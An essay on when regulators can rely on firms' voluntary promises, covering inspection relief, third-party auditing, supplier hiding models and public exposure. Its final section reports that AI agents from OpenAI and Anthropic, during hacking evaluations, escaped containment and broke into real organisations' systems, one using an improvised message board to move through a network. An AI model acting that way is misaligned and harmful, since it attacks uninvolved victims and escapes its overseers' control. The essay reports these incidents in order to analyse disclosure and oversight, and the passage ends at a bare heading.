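After disclosing, facilities received 17% fewer Clean Air Act inspections than would be expected from the comparison group's record. Facilities with no recent violations on record received 23% fewer inspections, while those with a recent violation or enforcement action saw no detectable reduction.

Accidental releases of toxic chemicals, from events such as ruptured tanks, followed a similar pattern. They fell by 23% at disclosing facilities with clean records, relative to similar facilities that had not disclosed. At disclosing facilities with blemished records, the estimated fall was 7% and could easily have been due to chance. Regulators were therefore relaxing their checks mainly on the facilities that were improving. A disclosure seems to have been useful to regulators only when combined with the facility's past record,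 which inspectors had helped to compile.

Matching can't rule out other causes. A new manager might decide both to disclose a violation and to replace the old tanks, in which case disclosure would predict fewer accidents without causing them. Inspectors could still use it as a guide. A more serious problem is that facilities report their own accidental releases, so part of the improvement could come from facilities reporting fewer releases rather than having fewer. But recorded violations would be a worse measure, because inspectors who visit a facility less often have fewer chances to find any. The version of Toffel and Short's study published in 2011 reached similar overall conclusions about inspection relief and performance.

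The EPA has also used the threat of more inspections to persuade firms to audit themselves. In a letter to small steel mills, it described its disclosure policy as a chance to fix problems before a planned increase in inspections. Mills that volunteered might then have been inspected less than those that didn't, even if their own inspections had not fallen. A study that compared only the two groups would find relief for volunteers whether their inspections had fallen or the other mills' had risen.

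### More inspections in Mexico

Mexico's Clean Industry programme explicitly exempts certified plants from inspections for at least two years. To get a certificate, a plant pays for an audit by a private auditor from a government list and makes any changes needed to meet the legal emissions standards. The programme opened to some private firms in about 1997, and the number of certified plants grew from 228 in 2000 to 2,568 in 2007.

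Foster and Gutierrez argue that authorities used certification to screen plants, and that this led to more inspections and better targeting. In their model, certified plants can be inspected less even as total inspections rise. The regulator knows that compliance generally costs more in cement, for example, than in wooden furniture, but not what it costs each plant, so it sets one inspection rate for each industry.

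In a hypothetical industry with 100 plants, inspectors visit 20% of them a year, making 20 visits. Raising the rate to 30% would take ten more visits and bring eight more plants into compliance. If one more compliant plant is worth the cost of one visit, the increase isn't worthwhile. Then 25 plants that were already complying get certificates, and inspectors stop visiting them. At the old rate, the other 75 plants need only 15 visits. Raising their rate to 30% takes just 7.5 more visits and still brings eight more plants into compliance, so the regulator raises the rate.

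| | Before certification | After certification |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection rate for the 25 plants that certify | 20% | 0% |
| Inspection rate for the other 75 plants | 20% | 30% |
| Total visits a year | 20 | 22.5 |

Total visits don't have to rise. If the higher rate had brought only five more plants into compliance, the regulator would have kept the 20% rate and made 15 visits. The argument also requires that the certified plants would have complied anyway. If they had been violating, exempting them would be safe only as long as the audit had fixed their problems.

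Foster and Gutierrez inferred which plants certified by finding which version of the model fit data on 160 manufacturing industries, because they did not observe each plant's cost of complying. The table below groups the industries by inspections per plant in 1992–95.

| Inspections per 100 plants, 1992–95 | Inspections that found a violation, 1992–95 | Inspections that found a violation, 2003–06 | Plants certified |
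|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 2 | 84% | 50% | 4% |
| 2 to 10 | 79% | 65% | 3% |
| 10 to 30 | 81% | 65% | 6% |
| More than 30 | 83% | 67% | 10% |

Before the programme, inspectors found violations about equally often in every group. The model predicts this if inspectors visit an industry more when compliance there is expensive. Once the programme began, certification was most common in the heavily inspected industries. Foster and Gutierrez found that these patterns fit the model only if the plants that certified had the lowest compliance costs in their own industry.

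The volunteers were therefore relatively clean plants in relatively dirty industries. This makes sense if the certificate is meant to change what people believe. A clean explosives factory gains much more from a certificate than a clean furniture factory, which everyone already expects to be clean. But the inference depends on a model that fits the data only if compliance costs within each industry follow one particular mathematical distribution, a result that Foster and Gutierrez describe as "perhaps a bit unnerving".

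### Testing the effect of certification on inspections

Foster and Gutierrez compared inspection rates in 1992–95 with those in 2003–06. They estimate that rates rose more in industries that inspectors had already visited often, where certification was also more common. They divided inspections by all plants, including exempt ones, so the result doesn't simply reflect the same number of visits spread over fewer plants.

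The unadjusted data show the opposite, with inspection rates rising less where they had started high. Imprecise early rates would explain some of this, because an industry with an unusually high count in one period tends to have a lower one in the next. Foster and Gutierrez correct for this by using inspection rates in the same industries in the United States to predict the Mexican rates. The relationship then becomes positive, but the estimates are imprecise. They found no similar pattern between 1992–95 and 1995–96, before private firms could join, which suggests inspectors were not already moving towards industries with high early rates. However, Mexico's environmental agency changed a good deal over the following decade and may have changed its priorities for other reasons.

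Foster and Gutierrez also used satellite measurements of airborne particles in 2,737 postal areas to see whether the air became cleaner between 2000 and 2006. It improved detectably more in areas whose industries received more inspections, but not in areas with more certified plants. Combining their estimates, they calculate that 10% more certification reduced the satellite measure by 4.5% by making extra inspections possible.

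I find the direction of this result more convincing than its size. Foster and Gutierrez used each area's distance to the nearest auditors to isolate the inspections that resulted from certification, since getting certified costs less for plants close to an auditor. With this method, the estimated effect of inspections on air quality is about 30 times as large as in a simple regression. The estimate for certified plants is too imprecise to tell whether they became cleaner or dirtier.

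In *The Informational Role of Voluntary Certification* (2013), Foster and Gutierrez describe certification as a complement to mandatory inspections in low-income countries. Certificates replaced inspections at certified plants but made the regulator's inspections of the remaining plants more productive.

### Exemptions for safe workplaces

Since 1982, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has run the Voluntary Protection Program, which exempts members from routine inspections. OSHA considers a firm's record before admitting it, a step the 33/50 program did not include. Toffel and Short recommend this kind of screening because they found that disclosure reliably indicated improvement only at facilities with clean records.

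Screening makes the programme's effect hard to measure. If only workplaces with low injury rates can join, members will have lower injury rates than other workplaces even if membership changes nothing. The US General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that OSHA lacked the data to fully assess its voluntary programmes, including this one, which was then 22 years old.

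The exemption removes some of the evidence needed to assess it, because routine inspections are one way to find out whether members are still as safe as when they joined. OSHA could keep inspecting a random sample of members, which would cost much less than inspecting all of them and would show whether safety standards were slipping under the exemption.

### Inspections and third-party audits

All of these studies measure visits by government inspectors, so the results may not carry over to third-party audits. In Mexico, a private audit replaced government inspections. A plant with a 10% chance of inspection each year has a 19% chance of at least one visit in two years, but the same plant had to undergo an audit to get a certificate. Outside checks on certified plants may therefore have increased even though the government stopped visiting them. However, a plant that chooses and pays its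 own auditor may get a gentler check.

In the American programmes, by contrast, participants received fewer inspections after promising to monitor themselves, under the Audit Policy, or to cut their emissions, under 33/50, which required no outside audit. In both cases, fewer inspections meant less outside checking, unless someone other than the government was also monitoring them.

The studies also mostly count visits, so they would record a switch to rarer but deeper inspections as relief.

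Who pays for the check also matters. When a government inspector skips a volunteer, she can inspect another plant instead, and most of the benefit in Mexico seems to have come from this. If the law instead requires each firm to hire its own auditor, exempting a volunteer saves that firm money but doesn't pay for an audit of anyone else. Other firms get more scrutiny only if good auditors are scarce and the exemption frees some of their time, or if the regulator uses what it saves on supervising the volunteer's audit to check the others more closely.

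## What outside checking adds to a promise

Inspecting companies less often because they joined a voluntary programme is safe only if they keep their promises with less oversight. The American chemical industry ran one of the best-known voluntary programmes for about a decade without outside verification, so its record gives some idea of what promises achieve on their own.

### Responsible Care before outside verification

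The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's US trade association, launched Responsible Care in 1989. Its roughly 180 member firms, which produced most of the industry's output, had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that these codes prescribed activities rather than results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, so a firm could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

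Each firm assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which nobody outside the firm had to verify. The association's policy was to expel firms that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled one, and antitrust rules often limit how far competitors can punish one another. A member of its board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The nuclear power industry's association was tougher. It twice gave its assessments to the federal regulator, which then made its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

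Scholars disagreed about whether a programme like Responsible Care could work. Some thought executives would be embarrassed to lag behind their peers, would come to share the values in the codes, or would learn better methods at the association's workshops. Others expected polluting firms to join to hide their poor performance, and members to adopt the codes without following them. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists free riding as a further problem.

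King and Lenox tested these predictions by comparing members with chemical firms that hadn't joined. Members had worse environmental performance than non-members and were reducing their toxic emissions more slowly, according to King's later account of the research, the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*

The comparison with non-members matters because the whole industry was getting cleaner. Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Anyone who tracked only the members would have seen their emissions fall and might have credited the programme.

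Members' worse performance could reflect which firms belonged to the association. Their slower improvement is stronger evidence against the programme, since dirtier firms usually have more cheap reductions left to make. It still doesn't prove that joining slowed anyone down, because members might have made products whose emissions were harder to cut. King and Lenox suggest that a shared code could do harm by making the worst firms harder to spot once every firm has adopted it. Without the code, firms would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could pick out the worst.

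The industry resisted these findings at first, then changed the programme's leadership, introduced third-party verification and set up a system to discipline and help firms that fell short. King reports that research published in 2005 found members had become more likely to have environmental management systems that were reducing their generation of toxic chemicals. He says only that the reforms seem to have had a positive effect. Because the industry introduced verification and discipline together, the improvement doesn't show what either would have done alone.

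### Surveillance and explicit threats

Government inspection may also affect whether firms keep their promises. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. They compared facilities that had promised to monitor their own compliance under the EPA's Audit Policy with facilities that had not, and examined what distinguished those that kept the promise.

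Facilities were more likely to follow through on their promises if regulators kept them and their competitors under heavy surveillance, meaning routine inspections that happen whether or not a facility promises anything. They were less likely to follow through if they had made the promise in response to an explicit threat of sanctions against particular firms, like the EPA's letter to small steel mills.

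One explanation is that signing reduces the threat, which is much of what a threatened firm wants, so the firm then has less reason to spend money on keeping its promise. Frequent inspections, by contrast, continue after the firm signs. Short and Toffel give more weight to motivation, arguing that a firm pushed into a promise is less likely to feel that it ought to keep it. But regulators choose which firms to threaten, and those firms may already have been less able or willing to reform.

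This result complicates the case for a background threat. A threat can get an industry to make a larger commitment, as in Segerson and Miceli's model, but the regulator may still have to make sure that firms carry it out. The result also suggests a limit to inspection relief. Toffel and Short had found that inspections fell by about 17% after disclosures under the same policy. Most inspections continued, so their finding is little guide to what would happen if inspections stopped.

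Short and Toffel found that facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through on their commitments to self-regulate. A regulator that accepts promises from its worst offenders instead of inspecting them is therefore relying on the firms least likely to keep them. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can draw on firms' sense of obligation but can't replace enforcement based on deterrence.

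### When the audited firm pays the auditor

An outside audit helps only if the auditor reports accurately. In most third-party audits, the firm being audited chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports bad news risks losing a client.

Suppose a careful audit costs an auditor $3,000 more than inventing plausible figures, and an honest report of a violation would lose a client worth $5,000 in future profit. The auditor then gains $8,000 by filing a false report. If someone later repeats the measurements and has a 20% chance of exposing the false report, the auditor will be honest only if exposure would cost the auditor at least $40,000. If a central body assigns and pays auditors instead, the client can't switch auditors, and a penalty of $15,000 is enough. Repeat measurements are still necessary, because without them the auditor could save $3,000 by inventing the figures.

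Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a reform of this kind in the Indian state of Gujarat. The law there already required highly polluting plants to have third-party audits, but the plants chose and paid the auditors. The experiment, which the researchers describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran for two years with the state's pollution regulator and covered 473 plants. The researchers divided the plants at random. One group continued under the old rules, while the other had audits with these changes:

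- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers went back to some of the plants and repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. The researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors chose figures that would pass. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as legal when it was not.

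The auditors already knew how to measure pollution. Some auditing firms worked under both systems during the experiment, and they reported more honestly when the central pool paid them and the engineers might check their work. The false reports were therefore mostly a result of incentives, and better training alone would probably not have stopped them.

Plants audited under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a moderate improvement equal to about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The reductions came mostly from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as closure, for extreme violations. Honest reports might have changed nothing if the regulator had never acted on them.

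Because plants were randomly assigned to the new audits, this is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than the comparisons of volunteers with other firms. But every plant in the experiment had a mandatory audit, so the results measure the value of a better audit rather than of having one at all. The researchers also changed several things at once, so the overall result can't separate the effect of independent payment from that of the repeat measurements.

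The experiment concerned legal limits, but auditors face the same kind of conflict of interest when they check voluntary promises. The conflict is probably worse there, because a firm that arranges its own audit can also choose to stop being audited.

### When more auditing leads to more hiding

In Gujarat the auditors themselves produced the false reports. Firms can also deceive an honest auditor by coaching workers, keeping a second set of records or moving dangerous work to another building. Plambeck and Taylor (2016), in *Supplier Evasion of a Buyer's Audit*, modelled a supplier that can spend money on preventing harm or on hiding its failings from a buyer's auditor. They found that more auditing can lead the supplier to hide more and take less care.

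A simplified version with invented numbers shows how. Let *s* be the chance that a factory is safe, *h* the chance that the supplier can hide a failing, and *a* the chance that an auditor would find a failing that nobody had hidden. An unsafe factory costs the supplier $4 million on average in accidents, whatever the auditor finds. If the auditor does find the failing, the supplier also loses a contract worth $10 million. Safety costs 5*s*² and hiding costs *h*², both in millions of dollars, so each further improvement in either costs more than the last. The supplier's expected cost is

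(1 − *s*)[4 + 10*a*(1 − *h*)] + 5*s*² + *h*²

The supplier spends on safety until the cost of a little more equals what it saves, and does the same for hiding. That gives two conditions:

10*s* = 4 + 10*a*(1 − *h*)

2*h* = 10*a*(1 − *s*)

In the first condition, a supplier that hides failings successfully gains less from safety, because a failing that no auditor will see does it less damage. In the second, a supplier gains less from hiding if its factory is safe, because there are no failings to hide. These results come from solving the two conditions together.

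| Chance that the auditor finds an unhidden failing | Chance that the factory is safe | Chance that hiding works | Chance that the audit records a failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 47% | 26% | 3.9% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% | 5.0% |
| 30% | 45% | 82% | 3.0% |

Increasing auditing up to 20% makes the factory safer. Beyond that, the supplier spends its money on hiding failings, and the factory becomes more dangerous. The audit results would mislead the buyer, because recorded failings drop from 5% to 3% as safety gets worse.

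More auditing raises the return to safety directly, but only to the extent that hiding fails. It also encourages hiding, which lowers the return to safety. Auditing backfires when the indirect effect is larger. If *H*′ is the cost of a little more hiding and *H*″ is the rate at which that cost rises, the condition in this version is

(1 − *h*) × *H*″ < *H*′

Plambeck and Taylor's version, which they call the backfiring condition, also depends on how steeply the cost of hiding rises. Here *H*′ is 2*h* and *H*″ is 2, so auditing backfires once hiding works more than half the time. If that cost rose very steeply, the supplier would not hide much more when auditing increased, and the extra auditing would make the factory safer.

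Anything else that increases what a supplier loses from a failed audit has the same effect as more auditing. Under the backfiring condition, a buyer that publicises bad results or pays a higher price for the goods gives the supplier more reason to hide problems. Plambeck and Taylor find that squeezing the supplier's profit margin can make it take more care under the same condition. Applying this generally would be unwise, since a supplier with thin margins may also cut corners to survive.

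A better response is to make hiding harder. If hiding costs 2*h*² instead of *h*², the factory audited at 30% is safe 61% of the time instead of 45%, and hiding works only 29% of the time. Unannounced visits, access to original records and interviews with workers away from the factory would all make hiding harder. As in Heyes's model, a regulator that can't make its visits more thorough may be better off not increasing their number.

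### One audit for several buyers

A supplier with many customers may not much fear losing one of them. *Improving Supplier Compliance Through Joint and Shared Audits with Collective Penalty* (Caro, Chintapalli and colleagues, 2018) examines what happens when customers act together, using a model with two identical buyers and one supplier. Each buyer chooses how thoroughly to audit, and the supplier chooses how likely it is to comply with safety rules. The paper compares three systems. In the first, the buyers audit separately, and each drops the supplier only if the supplier fails that buyer's own audit. In a shared system, the buyers still audit separately but exchange results, and both drop the supplier if it fails either audit. In a joint system, they split the cost of one audit, and both drop the supplier if it fails.

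The supplier's response depends on what non-compliance would cost it compared with the cost of complying. Let *r* measure this for one buyer. Let *G* be what a buyer gains by catching a non-compliant supplier, which is the scandal it avoids minus the profit it gives up on the goods, and let *A* measure the cost of auditing. With separate audits, the chance that the supplier complies is

*rG*/(*A* + *rG*)

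and with a joint audit it is

2*rG*/(*A* + 2*rG*)

The joint audit doubles *r* in this formula because the supplier now loses both contracts after one failure, and because the buyers, each paying only half the bill, choose a more thorough audit. The table uses values from the researchers' illustrations, in which *r* is about 1.19 and *G* is 100, with *A* also set at 100.

| Arrangement | Chance that an audit detects non-compliance | Chance that the supplier complies |
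|---|---|---|
| Separate audits, separate penalties | 23% for each buyer | 54% |
| Separate audits, shared results and penalty | 15% for each buyer | 65% |
| One joint audit, shared penalty | 30% | 70% |

Each buyer spends less on the joint audit than it would on a separate audit, and the joint audit is more likely to detect non-compliance. The supplier is worse off because it spends more on compliance. With these values, however, each buyer gains more than the supplier loses, so the buyers could compensate the supplier for its loss and still be better off.

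Sharing audit results can also make a supplier comply less than it would under separate audits. This happens when compliance is expensive and audits are very cheap, because each buyer leaves the auditing to the other. The effect can be small. With *r* at 0.63 and *A* at 5, the chance of compliance falls from 93% to 91%.

Caro and colleagues had in mind the arrangements retailers made after the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013. European retailers set up the Accord on Fire and Building Safety, and North American retailers set up a similar alliance. Both used common safety standards and collective penalties. The model gives a reason to expect such arrangements to work, but it isn't evidence that they did.

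This model assumes the supplier can't hide anything, which may make the joint penalty look safer than it is. In the hiding example above, suppose an audit has a 15% chance of finding an unhidden failing. If a second buyer would also leave, a failed audit costs the supplier $20 million instead of $10 million. The chance that the factory is safe then falls from 49% to 45%, because the supplier has more reason to hide failings. The joint audit would have to make hiding harder as well as failure more expensive. Two buyers sharing the bill could perhaps afford that, for instance by paying for a longer visit or for interviews away from the factory.

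### What supplier codes have achieved

Since the 1990s, many multinational companies have promised to make their suppliers treat workers decently, usually by publishing a code of conduct and auditing factories against it. A code may help buyers find better suppliers even if it doesn't change how any supplier treats its workers. Vandenbroucke (2023) reviewed 33 empirical studies in *The portrayal of effectiveness of supplier codes of conduct* to see whether codes improve working conditions.

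Ten of the studies found little or no improvement, and five found the codes effective. Most of the rest found that results varied between factories or kinds of labour right. Eight studies found gains in health and safety. Codes rarely helped workers form unions or bargain collectively, and two studies found that codes had made some conditions worse.

Health and safety may have improved most because auditors can observe it directly. An auditor can count fire extinguishers, but workers may be afraid to say that managers punish union members. Even physical dangers can fall outside an audit's scope. Vandenbroucke cites research showing that auditors of labour conditions disregarded the structural safety of buildings, the problem that caused the Rana Plaza collapse.

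Sixteen of the studies measured progress with audit reports. This is a serious problem if suppliers learn to hide violations, because scores then rise as factories get better at passing audits. Vandenbroucke found several accounts of suppliers hiding violations for fear of losing the buyer. In a study of Nike's suppliers, 80% of factories failed to improve despite consistent monitoring, and some got worse. This at least shows that hiding violations doesn't always raise scores.

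Vandenbroucke considers data from externally financed monitors more reliable than data from private auditors, because buyers' interests are less likely to bias the monitors. Her examples are the Better Factories Cambodia programme, run by the International Labour Organization, and the Fair Wear Foundation. But independent monitoring did not guarantee progress. A study of 288 Fair Wear audits found no substantial improvement in chemical safety at garment factories.

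Some promises that were at first mostly for show later gained substance. In 2004, researchers interviewed workers at nine Chinese toy suppliers, away from the factories and without warning their employers, and found little or no real improvement. When they returned in 2009, conditions had improved. The researchers thought that the number of audits and more trusting relationships with buyers had contributed, along with outside factors. With nine factories and no comparison group, they couldn't separate the effect of the audits from that of other changes in China over the same period.

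A company's commitment to its promises can also weaken over time. The toy company Mattel at first shared the cost of carrying out its code of conduct, and conditions at its suppliers improved drastically. After three years its commitment began to decline because it was spending much more than its competitors. An industry-wide audit requirement would have put those competitors under the same pressure.

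Scrutiny from other people seems to help auditors too. In one study, factories with unions improved their audit scores 20% faster than factories without them. Hewlett-Packard's suppliers in countries with weak labour regulators did better where civil society was freer. Suppliers also complied more in countries with strong labour law and effective enforcement. Vandenbroucke concludes that codes need public regulation to supplement them. The comparison between countries fits that view, although countries with strong labour law may differ in other ways that make factories safer.

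### When an audit strengthens a promise

An audit changes what a firm does only if the auditor can detect a broken promise and reports it, and someone then penalizes the firm. The chance of a penalty is roughly the product of the chances of these steps, so failure at any step can make the audit useless.

The firm in the earlier example keeps a promise that costs it $3 million only if it faces at least a 30% chance of a $10 million penalty. If the auditor has an 80% chance of seeing a breach and an 80% chance of reporting what she sees, and half of her reports lead to a penalty, the chance of a penalty is 32%, and the firm keeps its promise. If she fears losing the client and reports only half of the breaches she sees, the chance falls to 20%, and the firm breaks its promise. Giving her complete access would raise the chance only to 25%, which isn't enough to fully make up for her conflict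 of interest.

An auditor's chance of seeing a breach depends on access. A visit that is announced weeks ahead and limited to documents the firm chooses mostly tests how well the firm prepares. As the hiding model shows, making such visits more frequent can do harm, so auditors should get better access before they visit more often.

How likely an auditor is to report a breach depends on who pays the auditor and whether anybody checks the work. The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence for changing both, though it doesn't show whether changing only one would be enough. Checking is easiest when the audit produces a number that somebody else can verify. An engineer can return to a chimney and measure its emissions again, at least if conditions have not changed much. For a judgement about whether managers take safety seriously, the closest equivalent may be to have a second auditor review the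 same evidence without seeing the first one's conclusions.

A fine is only one possible consequence. Gujarat's regulator could close plants, buyers can take their orders elsewhere, and a trade association can expel a member. Responsible Care had an expulsion rule from the start but never used it. King's essay lists direct sanctions and impartial evaluation among the features of effective self-regulation, and notes that effective programmes often rely on regulators or campaigners for the sanctions.

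An industry could meet all these conditions voluntarily if its members paid into a common fund, let an outside body assign the auditors and agreed in advance to penalties. But a firm could refuse to join if it expected to fail an audit, or leave once it started failing. A law can stop the firm from dismissing its auditor, though it can't make the auditor more perceptive.

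## Public exposure of broken promises

When no law punishes a firm for breaking its promise, people who read about the failure may still penalize the firm. Public exposure is the publication of a firm's failures by regulators, auditors, journalists, campaigners, staff or the firm itself. It differs from mandatory disclosure, which requires every firm to publish the same kind of information, good or bad, as when restaurants must display their hygiene grades. It also differs from an audit, whose results may stay private.

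*Shaming and compliance* defines naming and shaming as publicly identifying a wrongdoer to embarrass them into behaving better. Public exposure is broader because it doesn't require an intent to embarrass. For example, it includes a company admitting a failure because it expects the news to come out anyway.

### How exposure affects a firm

A firm can lose customers and staff after public exposure. One week after OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, publicised widespread violations at a flavouring manufacturer, Starbucks ended its relationship with the company, according to Duke University. Exposure can also serve as a warning to other firms, show regulators where to look and make legislators more willing to pass a law.

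The basic inspection model helps show when exposure reduces the need for audits. With a $10 million fine, the firm in the earlier example installs its filter only if the chance of detection is at least 20%. If bad publicity would cost the firm another $10 million, a 10% chance is enough. The regulator can then halve its inspections, but it can't stop them if newspapers learn about missing filters only from inspectors.

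Suppose neighbours can also spot a missing filter, and the regulator fines the firm when they do. If the neighbours have a 4% chance of noticing, inspectors need only about a 6% chance of noticing it themselves for the firm to comply. If the neighbours have a 10% chance, the firm complies without any inspections. Exposure can therefore replace audits only if someone other than an auditor can discover the failure.

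The other effects don't all reduce auditing. A warning to other firms makes each inspection more valuable, because one visit influences many workplaces. A tip about a particular firm saves the regulator some searching but usually leads to a closer look at that firm. And if exposure leads to an audit law, every firm may face more checks.

### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

In 2009 OSHA began sending a press release to local newspapers and trade publications whenever an inspection led to a fine of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff to measure how publicity about one workplace affected others.

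A plant fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but OSHA was more likely to publicise the larger fine. Johnson compared later inspections of other workplaces in the same area and industry. If workplaces near the publicised plants improved more, publicity was the likely cause. OSHA had told only its own staff about the cutoff for publicity, so firms had no reason to bargain for a fine just below it.

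Workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres of a plant whose fine was publicised had 73% fewer violations. The effect was smaller further away but extended to 50 kilometres. The 73% reduction is surprisingly large, since earlier research had found that an OSHA inspection reduced later violations at the inspected workplace by 28% to 48%.

Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to match the effect of one press release. He explained the calculation to the magazine Safety+Health, in *‘Regulation by Shaming’*. In the three years after a press release, OSHA typically made about 311 inspections of other workplaces in the same industry within 50 kilometres, and violations there fell by about 30%. An inspection reduces violations by 48%, so the press release had about five eighths of the effect of an inspection at each workplace. Five eighths of 311 is 194, which is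 close to the published 210.

Johnson's 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming* had estimated that one press release had the same effect as at least 40 inspections. The size of the effect is therefore less certain than its direction, though even 40 inspections would be a large effect for one press release.

Researchers can count violations only at workplaces that inspectors visit, so the comparison could be misleading if publicity changed where inspectors went. But Johnson also found fewer inspections triggered by deaths and other serious accidents, which is better evidence that workplaces became safer. Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA before the policy began, told Safety+Health that too many other things affect injuries to credit a press release. Comparing workplaces around the cutoff largely addresses this objection, since those other things should be similar on both sides. Foulke also pointed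 out that a firm with many small violations could escape publicity.

The effect depended on who could act on the news. *Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the research, reports that workplaces improved where unions were strong but not where they were weak. Johnson's 2022 slides for *Regulation by Shaming* also report larger effects in areas with robust local newspapers. An AI developer's staff may be hard to replace and so have leverage like a strong union's, but only over failures they learn about.

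Every press release reported what an inspector had found, so these results don't show that publicity can work without inspections. If one inspection in 100 leads to a press release that deters as much as 210 inspections, the 100 inspections deter as much as 310 would without publicity, or about three times as much per inspection. In Milgrom and Roberts's terms, publicity and inspections are complements. An agency could use publicity to achieve the same compliance with fewer inspections, but it would still need some inspections to produce findings it could publicise.

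The press releases also concerned violations of law, whereas a voluntary promise may be too vague for a newspaper to report confidently that a firm has broken it.

### When the threat of exposure makes firms disclose less

Campaigners are often harder on companies that claim to be virtuous than on those that make no such claim. Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, give the example of BP, which publicised its efforts against global warming and was denounced at the 2002 Earth Summit. Exxon, which was loudly sceptical about climate change, attracted less attention from activists.

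Lyon and Maxwell define greenwash as publishing good news about a firm's environmental or social performance without fully disclosing the bad, so that the firm looks better than it is. In their model, a firm has two activities, each of which can succeed or fail. The manager may or may not learn the results before reporting, and he can withhold a result but can't lie about it. An activist may investigate the firm, and penalises it if it reported a success while hiding a failure.

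In an invented example, a success adds $10 million to the firm's market value and a failure adds nothing. The manager has a 50% chance of learning each result in time, and has learned of one success and one failure. Hiding the failure brings an expected penalty of $5 million. Investors know how likely the firm's activities are to succeed and use this to guess the results it leaves out.

| Chance that each activity succeeds | Value if the firm reports both results | Value if it reports only the success, after the penalty | Value if it reports nothing |
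|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $10 million | $8 million | $3.5 million |
| 90% | $10 million | $14 million | $15.5 million |

Without the penalty, both firms would report only success. With the penalty, the firm with poor prospects reports both success and failure. Investors already expected it to fail, so admitting failure does it little harm, and success is good news. The firm with good prospects reports nothing, because investors assume it has probably succeeded but doesn't know the result yet.

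The threat of exposure therefore always reduces greenwash in the model, but it can also reduce what the public learns. If the penalty is large enough to end selective reporting altogether, a firm with mixed results stays silent when

*r* > 1/(2 − *θ*)

where *r* is the chance that an activity succeeds and *θ* is the chance that the manager knows the result. When *θ* is 50%, firms with more than a 67% chance of success stay silent. When it is 90%, only those above 91% do. Investors are more suspicious of silence from a firm that should know its own results. Lyon and Maxwell see this as a reason for governments to encourage environmental management systems, which keep managers better informed.

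Some evidence fits the model. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil in 1989, major oil companies on average doubled the space they gave to environmental issues in their annual reports. Research on thousands of companies in 46 countries, summarised by LSE (2016), suggests that scrutiny from civil society affects how selectively companies disclose. Neither finding tests the prediction that good performers go quiet, but Lyon and Maxwell cite interviews in which many managers said they avoided promoting their good works for fear of seeming self-serving.

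The model suggests that, under voluntary commitments, punishing firms for incomplete reports without requiring complete ones may lead some careful firms to publish less. Exposure can also backfire by encouraging firms to hide failures from auditors, under the condition Plambeck and Taylor identify. Firms cannot legally stay silent under a law that specifies what they must report, but they can still avoid learning things they would have to report.

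### How two AI companies' failures became public

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that can take a series of actions on a computer by itself. OpenAI was testing the agents on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the open internet.

Hugging Face found the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole attack. OpenAI did not yet know that the agents were its own. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to find evidence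 implicating its own agents the next day, and it claimed responsibility on 21 July.

OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. On-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The public learned of this alert two months later, from OpenAI's own technical report.

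OpenAI's announcement prompted its rival Anthropic to review its own tests, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic’s Claude AI hacks three companies without authorization*. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. It notified the organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The earliest incidents dated from April. Two of the organisations said they had not noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third, as PBS reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

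| | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Anthropic's three breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Who first found the intrusion | The victim | Anthropic |
| When the developer identified its own role | 20 July, about a week after the attack peaked | 24 July, about three months after the earliest incidents |
| Who first told the public | The victim | Anthropic |
| Who helped examine it | METR and Redwood Research, on a limited set of questions | Irregular, Anthropic's evaluation partner |

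Journalists spread the news and pointed out gaps in the companies' accounts. Forlini, for example, noted that OpenAI's technical report did not include the prompt the company had given the agents. But the press did not make the original discovery in either case.

Anthropic's review shows that public exposure can warn other firms, and in this case it worked within days. But the result depended heavily on Anthropic's decision to look for breaches. A developer that ignored the news from OpenAI could have had similar breaches without anyone, including the victims, finding out.

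### What METR's investigation added

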